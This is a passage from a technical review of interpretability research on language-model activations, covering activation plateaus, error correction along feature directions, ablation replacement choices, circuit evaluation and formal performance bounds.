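Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages to test how training and model size affect the sharpness of the jump. They measured sharpness as the steepest slope of $D(\alpha)/D(1)$. If the output changes at a constant rate, the slope is 1 everywhere. Untrained OLMo models gave almost straight lines, and the jump sharpened as training went on. Larger OLMo and Qwen2 models had sharper jumps. The jump stopped sharpening earlier in the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 7 billion.

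Similar results appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. However, plateaus appeared in Gemma-2-9B in later experiments that rotated activations, so the exception may depend on the method or the model version.

The plateaus seem to come from the MLPs. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved between pairs of activations in GPT-2 Large and found that each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. The plateaus disappeared when they froze every MLP's output at its average over the path, but freezing the attention outputs had little effect. Plateaus also appeared in the version of the model that Baroni and colleagues had retrained to work without LayerNorm, so they don't depend on normalisation.

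Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, followed circles through pairs of activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured how fast a later activation changes as the starting point moves around the circle. The later activation changed slowly near each real activation, and between two real activations there was a barrier where it changed faster. Artificial activations with similar statistics usually had no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, depending on the model.

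A large enough change can move an activation across such a barrier. Finlayson and colleagues subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia text from the average for Chinese and added the difference to English activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's next token was then Chinese 59% of the time.

They predicted that steering would work better if it moved each activation to the slowest point of the neighbouring region instead of moving every activation the same distance. On web text, this produced Chinese tokens 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the best fixed distance. The gain is small, but it supports the view that the regions affect what the model writes.

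### Do models correct errors along feature directions?

One explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces a little noise along others. A model that computes with such features would need to suppress this noise while still responding to active features. It would therefore suppress a random change, which spreads thinly over many features like noise, but respond to a change of the same length along one feature.

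Plateaus alone are weak evidence for this kind of error correction. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that plateaus should appear even without superposition, in any model that behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions. Heimersheim replied that explaining the results still required some form of error correction, though not necessarily this kind.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore tested a more specific prediction, that a change along one feature direction should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long change along a mixture of two. They rotated activations after layer 2 and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 five-token texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the rotation angle at which this distance crossed a threshold.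 For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest effect that the weaker direction could produce alone.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the breaking angles for the two directions, and $\theta(\varphi)$ the breaking angle for the mixture $\cos\varphi\,d_1+\sin\varphi\,d_2$. They fitted an exponent $p$ to

$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta(\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\theta(\varphi)\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^p=1 .$$

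If $p=2$, the boundary of the plateau is an ellipse, and the model responds no differently to the pure directions than to their mixtures. The averaged squared Jacobian, $\Sigma$, describes only this case, and it can't single out more directions than the activation has dimensions. If $p>2$, the boundary bulges outwards between the two directions, so a change along a mixture has to be larger before the output changes.

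The study used six kinds of direction, three of which are candidates for features. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These directions covered 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The autoencoder directions belong to the most active features of a sparse autoencoder. An optimiser found the MELBO directions by searching for the changes with the largest effect on a later layer.

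The controls were uniformly random directions, principal components of the data, and averages of differences between unrelated activations. The last control differs from the contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
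| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Averaged unrelated differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result held in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, the threshold, the text source or the measure of the effect, and when they added the direction instead of rotating towards it. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions into random ones, the median fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.

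An exponent of 2.3 is a small departure from 2. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a sideways displacement $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a pure direction does. That is about 5% larger for $p=2.3$, and it would be 41% larger if each direction had an independent threshold. If the same formula held for 100 equally sensitive directions, a change spread evenly over them would have to be about 35% larger than a change along one direction, but the study tested only pairs.

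The true exponent may also be higher, because the contrastive directions probably match the model's features only roughly. In an artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

The study gives good evidence that models respond to some meaningful directions differently from mixtures of them. The contrastive directions are the strongest evidence, because that result has a close control and replications. The MELBO result is weaker evidence, because an optimiser that searches for sensitive directions tends to find ones that are more sensitive than their mixtures.

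The case for error correction is weaker. The exponent is a way to compare directions, but it doesn't measure whether later layers shrink an error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a more general robustness, or a tendency to return activations to a curved surface where real ones lie. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with high exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so an exponent above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature. Directions with an exponent of 2 can't be ignored either, because the output still responds to large enough changes along them.

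### Why a plateau is not an ignorable subspace

On a plateau, the output tolerates changes in many directions but only up to a limited length, whereas in an exactly ignorable subspace it tolerates changes of any length. A step function shows how each can exist without the other. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the output is

$$f(a,b)=\lfloor a\rfloor ,$$

which rounds $a$ down to a whole number and doesn't use $b$. In the data, $a$ is 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5.

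At $a=1.5$, we can move $a$ by anything less than 0.5 in either direction without changing the output. The activation is on a plateau, but $a$ isn't ignorable, because it completely determines the output. At $a=1.999$, raising $a$ by 0.001 changes the output, so there is almost no plateau on that side. But $b$ is still ignorable, and we can change it by a million without changing the output.

The derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both zero at every activation in the data. An average of squared derivatives would therefore rank the two directions equally, even though only one of them ever affects the output. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because every activation lies in the middle of a step.

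Real plateaus slope a little, so their derivatives are small but not zero. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the MLPs' Jacobians in GPT-2 Large were small on plateaus and rose sharply at the boundaries between them. Gradients measured at real activations can therefore understate how much the output depends on a direction that leads from one plateau to another. They may still rank directions correctly if the slopes on a plateau reflect the jumps at its edge, but this isn't guaranteed.

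Plateaus can also make the results of testing one direction at a time misleading. In the GPT-2 measurements, two real activations were about 40 units apart, and the output changed fastest after moving about 21 units from one toward the other. If the difference were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, patching a single direction would move the activation by only $40/\sqrt{768}\approx1.4$ units. The activation would stay well inside the plateau in each of the 768 tests, even though patching all the directions together would replace it with the other activation.

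Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested a related case in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda set aside the direction of the predicted token and the directions along which activations varied most between prompts. The thousands of remaining dimensions varied little and aligned only weakly with the next token's score, but intervening on them as a group still disrupted the models' output.

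Because of normalisation, a large enough change along almost any direction $v$ of the residual stream will alter the output for some inputs. Suppose every block normalises the stream before reading it, and we add $c\,v$ at the position that makes the prediction. Each later block receives an input of bounded size, so what it adds to the stream is bounded too. As $c$ grows, $c\,v$ dominates the stream, so the vector after the final normalisation becomes nearly the same for every input, and all the predictions approach a single distribution. If two inputs had different predictions before the change, a large enough $c$ must therefore change at least one of those predictions.

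The only exception is a direction that normalisation removes. In GPT-2, the all-ones direction is therefore the only direction in the residual stream at the predicting position that the output ignores exactly, and models with RMSNorm have none. Finlayson and colleagues ran into a similar effect when they pushed activations far along straight lines. The later layers added almost the same vector each time, which is one reason they used circles instead. The kernel of an MLP's down-projection doesn't have this limit, because no normalisation step comes between the hidden layer and that matrix.

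A large enough change to the residual stream will affect the output, so a test there should use changes at least as large as the differences between real activations within the subspace. Even that range may be too small for steering, which can move an activation further along a direction than ordinary text does.

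## How much can be removed, and does the result carry over to other inputs?

Removing a subspace is a bigger change than pushing the activation along one direction, because it deletes everything the activation contains in that subspace, often hundreds of dimensions at once. Some subspaces can be removed with little effect on the model's output. How many directions we can remove depends on how we choose them, what we replace them with and which inputs we test.

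### Keeping k directions

To remove a subspace by projection, we choose $k$ directions to keep, project the activation onto them with $PP^\top$, and replace the rest with its average:

$$h' = \mu + PP^\top(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation over a set of texts. We then run the rest of the model on $h'$ and measure how much the loss rises. Repeating this for different values of $k$ shows how many dimensions the model needs for a given loss.

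Principal component analysis, the usual way to choose the directions, keeps the $k$ along which the activations vary most. No other $k$ directions give a smaller average squared distance between $h$ and $h'$. But a small change in the activation can still change the output a lot.

Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, $a$ with a standard deviation of 10 and $b$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the output is $0.01a+b$. Then $a$ accounts for 99% of the activation's variance, so principal component analysis with one component keeps $a$ and drops $b$. But $a$ contributes 0.01 to the output's variance and $b$ contributes 1, so dropping $b$ removes 99% of the output's variance.

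For a linear output, the damage from removing a direction is the activations' variance along it times the square of the output's slope along it. A ranking by effect must therefore combine the covariance matrix of the activations, $C$, with the averaged squared Jacobian, $\Sigma$. One way is to rescale the activations so that all directions vary equally and then rank by gradient, which means taking the eigenvectors of $C^{1/2}\Sigma C^{1/2}$. With this method, $a$ in the example scores 0.01 and $b$ scores 1. For a real model, the ranking's accuracy depends on how accurate the linear approximation is.

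### Variance and effect in GPT-2 and Mistral

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested projection on GPT-2 small. After block 3, two of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of the variance in the residual stream. The table shows perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text when Salfati projected the stream onto its top principal directions in blocks 3 to 8. The last column converts each result into a rise in loss.

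| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |

Removing even the 512 directions that hold only a thousandth of the variance triples the perplexity, so they can't be ignored as a group. The evaluation used just 16 samples of text, but effects this large are unlikely to be sampling error.

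However, the table doesn't include 256 directions chosen another way. Those might do as badly or worse, so the table doesn't show that principal component analysis chooses badly.

The first token is an attention sink with a very long, nearly constant activation, which may also explain why so few dimensions hold so much variance. In samples of 256 tokens, a first-token activation about 48 times as long as the others would account for 90% of the variance by itself. The top direction would then mainly separate the first token from the rest, and we would learn little from it about what the model needs in order to predict the next word. Repeating the analysis without the first token would show whether this explanation is right.

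Salfati also compared variance with predictive power in Mistral 7B, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated directions in two sets of vectors, here the outputs of block 15 and of the last block, block 31. The 128 most predictive directions at block 15 overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions of highest variance, and they predicted the last block's output better.

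The two sets of directions are almost unrelated if overlap means the average squared cosine, because two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would then overlap by 3.1%. But the overlap would also be near chance if the method had fitted noise. Salfati fitted on 8,192 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token on each side, and at that ratio the method can find near-perfect correlations in random data unless regularisation prevents it. The analysis also predicts the last block's output, not the logits, and a direction can predict a later activation without affecting it. These problems make the analysis weaker evidence than the projections.

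### Is the output equally sensitive to every direction?

To explain the projection results, Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. Salfati measured sensitivity by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the activation's length along each principal direction, then averaging the change in the next token's log-probability over many tokens. The sensitivity was reportedly about the same for all 768 directions. Salfati concludes that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard.

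That conclusion doesn't follow. If sensitivity were uniform, importance would be proportional to variance, so the two directions with 90% of the variance would also have 90% of the importance. The projection results contradict this, so either the formula or one of the measurements must be misleading.

The sensitivity measurement is the most likely source of the problem. Noise is as likely to push the activation one way as the other, so its first-order effects on the log-probability cancel, and the average signed change would be close to zero for every direction. A 1% change is also far too small to move the activation off a plateau, whereas projecting onto eight dimensions is a large change.

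Even if the output were equally sensitive to every tested direction, there could still be an ignorable subspace, because the output may ignore a combination of those directions, like $(1,0,0,-1)$ in the toy model.

### What to put in place of the removed part

Removing part of a model's activations always means putting something else in its place. Suppose a component's output $h$ is 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the other half. One later computation returns $h$, and another returns $|h-10|$, which is 1 on every input. The table shows the average squared error in each result for four replacements for $h$.

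| Replacement for $h$ | Error in $h$ | Error in $\lvert h-10\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 81 |
| The mean, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The value from a random input | 2 | 0 |
| The best constant | 1 | 0 |

Replacing $h$ with zero causes a huge error in both cases, mostly because the component never produces zero. The mean is much closer to the real values, but the component never produces it either, so using the mean causes an error in $|h-10|$ even though that result carries no information about the input. A resampled value is always realistic, but it can be wrong for the input. For a linear result like the first, resampling always causes twice the squared error that using the mean does.

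Replacing a component's value with zero tests what happens if the component contributes nothing. Replacing it with the mean tests whether its deviations from the average matter, and resampling it tests whether it matters which input the value came from. Replacing it with the best constant tests whether the model could do without the information that component carries about the input.

In real models, replacing an output with its mean doesn't always do less damage than replacing it with zero. When Salfati skipped the MLP in Mistral's last block, which amounts to replacing its output with zero, perplexity rose by 3.05. Replacing the output with its mean raised perplexity by 4.51. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the attention heads identified as important on a given task also depend on the combination of replacement and metric, and that no combination recovers the full known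 set.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed using the best constant as the standard replacement. Let $M(x)$ be the model's normal prediction and $M_A(x,a)$ its prediction when component $A$ has the fixed value $a$. Optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\, g(a),\qquad g(a)=\mathbb E_x\,L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far the new prediction is from the original one. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

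Among all replacements that contain no information about the current input, $a^*$ gives the lowest average loss. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its average loss is the average of $g(a)$ over the values it takes, and an average can't be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. Zero, the mean and resampled values are all independent of the input, so none of them can do better than $a^*$.

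Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. A replacement deletes the information that the component carried, and it may also "spoof" later layers by giving them false or incoherent information. Any loss beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing, since the optimal constant deletes just as much information.

They measured both on GPT-2 small, using the same two-name task as Makelov and colleagues. For comparison, they used counterfactual replacement, which takes the value from the same prompt with different names. That keeps the value realistic, but every test needs a suitable pair of prompts, and some information about the original prompt remains. The table covers the model's attention heads and MLPs.

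| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information. With zero ablation, the share is almost nine tenths. Studies that use these replacements can therefore greatly overestimate how much a model depends on a component.

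The difference also matters when much of the model is removed at once. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components or connections that can perform a task when everything else is ablated. With circuits of 1,000 connections for the two-name task, replacing the ablated connections with optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than using counterfactual values, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than using resampled values.

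In another experiment, Li and Janson used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They replaced the later attention blocks' output at the predicting position with fitted constants. When they started at about layer 35, the loss relative to the full model's prediction was below 0.01. From there on, the prediction barely depends on new information from earlier positions.

A subspace can have a low loss under optimal ablation even when other changes to it do harm. In Llama-2, for example, a constant can replace the first token's vector, but removing the vector's dark part does harm. A low loss shows that an explanation can leave out how a component varies, but the explanation may still need to include the constant.

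### How small losses add up

If we remove only what has no effect at all on the output, we still have almost everything to explain, because only one dimension of GPT-2's residual stream qualifies. Accepting slightly worse predictions can make the model much simpler. Salfati replaced 218 million parameters in Mistral's last block with a linear map of 6.3 million, and perplexity rose by only 1.71.

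Simplifying many layers can raise perplexity a lot, even if simplifying each one raises it only a little. If simplifying each of 12 layers raises perplexity by 2%, and the increases multiply, the total rise is 27% ($1.02^{12}\approx1.27$). Over 80 layers, perplexity would be almost five times as high. To keep the total rise over 12 layers to 2%, each layer could add only about 0.17%.

The total increase can be smaller than multiplying suggests if later layers correct some of the errors, as they seem to on activation plateaus. It can also be larger, because we fit each simplification to the original model's activations, and simplifying earlier layers changes the activations that later layers receive. When Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence with linear maps, the share of variance that the maps explained fell from 94% to 60%, and perplexity rose by 151.

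The damage may also compound across the GPT-2 projections. If Salfati projected the stream six times, once in each block from 3 to 8, and each projection onto 256 dimensions multiplied the perplexity by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.21. A single projection might therefore raise perplexity by about 21%, which is still sizeable but much less than the increase in the table.

### What an average can hide

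The average difference between a simplified model's predictions and the original's can be small even when a few predictions are completely different. For example, if the predictions differ by 0.01 nats on 99% of inputs and by 5 nats on the other 1%, the average difference is only 0.06 nats.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such inputs. They took three published circuits, for completing a sentence with a name, choosing a later year and naming a function's next argument. They paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement values and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's prediction and the full model's for all million pairs.

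| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Function arguments | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

The average results are poor, partly because the replacement values came from prompts that differed in more ways than the original studies allowed, including the place and the object. The worst cases are much worse, and some follow a pattern. The names circuit often failed when the object was a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. If so, tests on most prompts would make those parts look removable even though the model uses them on romantic prompts.

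We can bound the error on most inputs by measuring it on a random sample. We take an error slightly above the desired percentile in the sample and calculate the chance that it exceeds the true percentile. If we use the sample's 96th percentile, 1,282 independently drawn inputs are enough to be 95% sure of a bound on the true 95th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 inputs. No sample size can bound the maximum without further assumptions, because the worst input may not be in the sample.

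More recently, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked how often circuits choose the same name as GPT-2 small, separately for the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and those it gets wrong. The table gives the results for the best-known circuit for this task, which researchers had found by hand.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong |
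|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal constant | about 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two names to choose from, and with optimal constants the circuit picks the right one on 90% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. It performs the task better than the model does, so it can't explain the model's mistakes. In one test set, GPT-2 made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts. At that rate, a circuit that doesn't reproduce most of the errors can still agree with the model about 99% of the time.

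Optimal ablation has this important limit because it minimises the average loss, which depends mostly on the common, easy cases. With resampling, the circuit reproduces GPT-2's errors better here, but it also differs more from GPT-2 on the prompts that GPT-2 gets right, so some of the matching errors may be luck.

Restoring some of the omitted heads brings back most of the missing errors, so those errors aren't random. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit, the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Those heads had looked removable because their effect shows up on fewer than one prompt in a hundred.

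The rarity of wrong answers doesn't fully explain why circuits preserve them less well. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections preserved 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of these gaps arise because models tend to be wrong when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change which one the model chooses. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but those on the two-name task remained.

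### Reduced models on new kinds of input

All these tests used inputs from the same source as the data used to choose what to keep. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the inputs change. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict the closing bracket that matches the most recent bracket still open.

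They then simplified the second layer's attention by projecting its queries and keys onto their top singular directions, calculated from 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original model was almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the four dimensions would have expected the original model to fail on inputs that it handles well.

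The likely reason is that the directions with the most variance carry only coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which is often enough to find the right bracket in familiar sequences. The original model also represents depth more finely, in directions with less variance, and needs that detail on harder inputs. With eight dimensions, the simplified model still failed in some cases at nesting depths of 11 and 12, deeper than any in training, where the original succeeded.

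Choosing the directions from more varied data might help, but it would help less if the finer features vary little in that data too. The problem also occurs without projection. Friedman and colleagues tried a simplification that uses no data, in which the model attends only to the token with the highest attention score. The simplified model closely matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. So judging a model by its simplified version can overestimate its ability as well as underestimate it.

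Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one head at a time, the models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one head that copies such names, keeping 16 of 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code that was nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

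The experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time. Larger models might have more redundancy, but simplifying a whole circuit could just as well widen the gap. Still, the results show that even a nearly perfect match on familiar data doesn't establish that the discarded directions can be ignored on other inputs.

### Checking every input in a region

We can also try to prove a bound for all inputs instead of sampling them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this for small image-recognition networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They joined a network and its circuit into one larger network that takes a single image and computes both outputs. They used verification software to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$ for every image within a small distance of a given one. In a second version, they fixed the image and let the replaced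 activations take any value that images in such a region can produce.

Of the circuits that passed a test on sampled images, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. When Hadad and colleagues varied the replacement values instead, 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or means as replacements passed. The circuits found with the verifier all passed, and most were slightly larger. For the CIFAR-10 images, a circuit had about 19 filters instead of 16, but finding it took around 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. The method doesn't yet work on large language models, and a guarantee for images close to a given one doesn't cover unfamiliar images.

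Hadad and colleagues also point out a problem with removing parts one at a time. Suppose the output is $v_1+v_2-v_3$, and $v_2$ always equals $v_3$. Removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone changes the output, so a search that tests single removals keeps both, even though removing them together changes nothing. One-at-a-time tests can therefore keep too much as well as too little.

### Proofs about a whole model

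In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved performance bounds that hold over every possible input, for models small enough to allow it. They trained 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it.

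Running a model on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs proves its accuracy. A shorter proof has to leave something out, and it is valid only if it assumes that whatever it leaves out takes the worst possible value. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". It is the opposite of optimal ablation, which assumes the best constant. The table gives the accuracy that some of their proofs guarantee, averaged over the models, and the number of arithmetic operations they need.

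| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Treat the model's parts separately | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three tokens | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also simplify the attention scores, with a careful error bound | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |
| The same, with a standard error bound | 28.4% | $2^{22}$ |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The proofs after it give much weaker guarantees.

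The attention scores are a good test of ignoring directions, because almost all of their structure lies in a single one. The table of scores between pairs of tokens has a largest singular value of about 7,800, while the next is about 13. Keeping only the first direction should therefore do almost no harm, but a proof must cover the case where all the small leftover errors reduce accuracy together. With a standard bound on those errors, the proof guarantees 28.4% accuracy. A bound that uses more of the matrices' structure recovers most of the lost guaranteed accuracy.

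The same thing happens inside the attention scores, which are a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately by its main direction, the proved bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. A weak guarantee therefore means that nobody has a short argument for why the errors cancel, not that the ignored part matters.

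Later work has extended the approach to other components. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to an MLP that adds numbers, replacing a check of every input with a shorter description of what the MLP computes. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers.

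The crosscoder proof shows why depth makes guarantees so difficult. If $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ bounds the error before layer $\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\delta_\ell,$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is the new error from simplifying layer $\ell$, and $K_\ell$ is the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between any two inputs. Suppose each of 12 layers adds an error of 0.01. If no layer stretches distances, the final bound is 0.12. If each can double them, it is about 41. The bound must use the greatest possible stretch even if real activations rarely meet it.

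For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the resulting bound is too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model, although it gives some information about a single MLP layer. Part of the error arises because the proof approximates each neuron's input by its largest feature. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on all the other features makes this approximation more accurate. In the model's middle layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty.

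Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of how errors typically combine. Such estimates could be far tighter, but they would need an assumption about which inputs are typical. The errors on romantic objects and unfamiliar bracket patterns arose where such assumptions failed.

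## Are different directions ignorable on different inputs?

A direction that doesn't affect the output on one input may affect it on another. We can ignore a direction in general only if it is ignorable on every input, which means it must lie in the intersection of the ignorable subspaces for all inputs. Even if each subspace is large, their intersection may contain only the zero vector.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the output is

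$$f(s,a,b)=s\,a+(1-s)\,b,$$

where $s$ is 1 for English texts and 0 for French ones. On English texts the output is $a$, so $b$ is ignorable. On French texts the output is $b$, so $a$ is ignorable. Neither is ignorable on both. If we choose the subspace separately for each text, we only have to explain $a$ or $b$ at any one time, but then we also have to explain $s$.

### How quickly the intersection shrinks

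Suppose a model has 4,096 directions and uses a random 46% of them on each text. One text then leaves 54% of the directions unused. If the choices are independent, ten texts leave

$$4{,}096\times0.54^{10}\approx9$$

directions that the model used on none of them, and twenty texts will probably leave none.

This calculation assumes that every text's unused directions come from the same list. If each text's unused subspace can point anywhere, the intersection shrinks even faster. Two random subspaces with $m$ and $n$ dimensions in a $d$-dimensional space intersect in $m+n-d$ dimensions, or only at zero if that number is negative. With 2,210 unused dimensions per text, two texts share 324 of them, and adding a third text leaves none.

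The subspaces for different real texts may overlap more than this. If the model never uses 100 particular directions, the intersection will contain them however many texts we test. So we have to measure the overlap.

### One subspace per text in Llama-3-8B

In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, the blogger tailcalled (2024) tried to measure this in Llama3-8b, which has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The blogger first ran the model on a text and stacked the vectors from all layers and tokens into one matrix. The singular value decomposition of that matrix ranks directions by how far the vectors extend along them.

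The next step was to keep only the top $n$ directions. Unlike the principal component projections described earlier, this one left the residual stream $h$ alone and restricted only the update $f(h)$ that each layer adds to it:

$$h_{\text{next}}=h+P_n f(h),$$

where $P_n$ projects onto the top $n$ directions. A binary search, which halves the range of candidates at each step, then found the $n$ at which the model gave the text the same probability as it did without the projection. For a short text that began "I believe the meaning of life is", the answer was 1,886 directions, or 46% of the total.

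With this projection, the model could still write about happiness, but its grammar was poor. It wrote about happiness even without a prompt, whereas the unmodified model mostly wrote garbled maths problems. So the model could predict the original text without the other 2,210 directions, but it needed some of them to write new text on the same subject.

The text's length also limits what we can conclude from the number 1,886. The text has a little over 70 tokens, so 32 layers give about 2,300 vectors, which can span at most 2,300 dimensions. Keeping those dimensions and discarding the rest would leave the text's activations unchanged. The activations therefore have no component along about 1,800 of the 2,210 discarded directions. The experiment doesn't test whether the output would respond to changes along these directions, so they could all be dormant, like $x_4$ in the toy model.

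tailcalled measured the overlap between the subspaces for four different prompts. The overlap between two subspaces is the trace of $PQ$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the projections onto them. This is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces. For random subspaces with $m$ and $n$ dimensions, it should be about $mn/4{,}096$. The measured overlaps matched this to within about 1%, though one might expect texts in the same language to share more.

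The overlap isn't a count of shared directions. Two random 1,886-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of 868, yet they would share no directions because their dimensions add up to less than 4,096.

A larger test used 1,291 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, most of them maths. Adding up the projections for all the texts gives each direction $v$ a score of

$$\sum_i \|P_i v\|^2,$$

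which is 1,291 if $v$ lies in every text's subspace and 0 if it lies outside all of them. The scores ranged from about 625 to almost the maximum. From this, tailcalled concluded that the model uses every direction on at least about half of the texts, and that it has no directions reserved for particular subjects.

A score of 625 could also mean that $v$ lies partly inside every text's subspace and fully inside none. In either case, the model used every direction on at least one text. But the subspaces aren't random. If they were, every score would lie within about 70 of the average, whereas the actual scores differ by more than 600. The model must use some directions on nearly all of these texts and others much less often.

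The post describes the work as "kind of a null result" after a few days of experiments, and it lists several choices that might have affected the outcome. Pooling the layers means a direction counts as used in every layer even if it matters in only one. Ranking directions by size instead of effect can keep large but unimportant ones, as the projections of GPT-2 suggest. Both choices probably make the subspaces too large. So the experiment is only weak evidence that Llama-3-8B has no ignorable directions.

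### Linear maps for a single input

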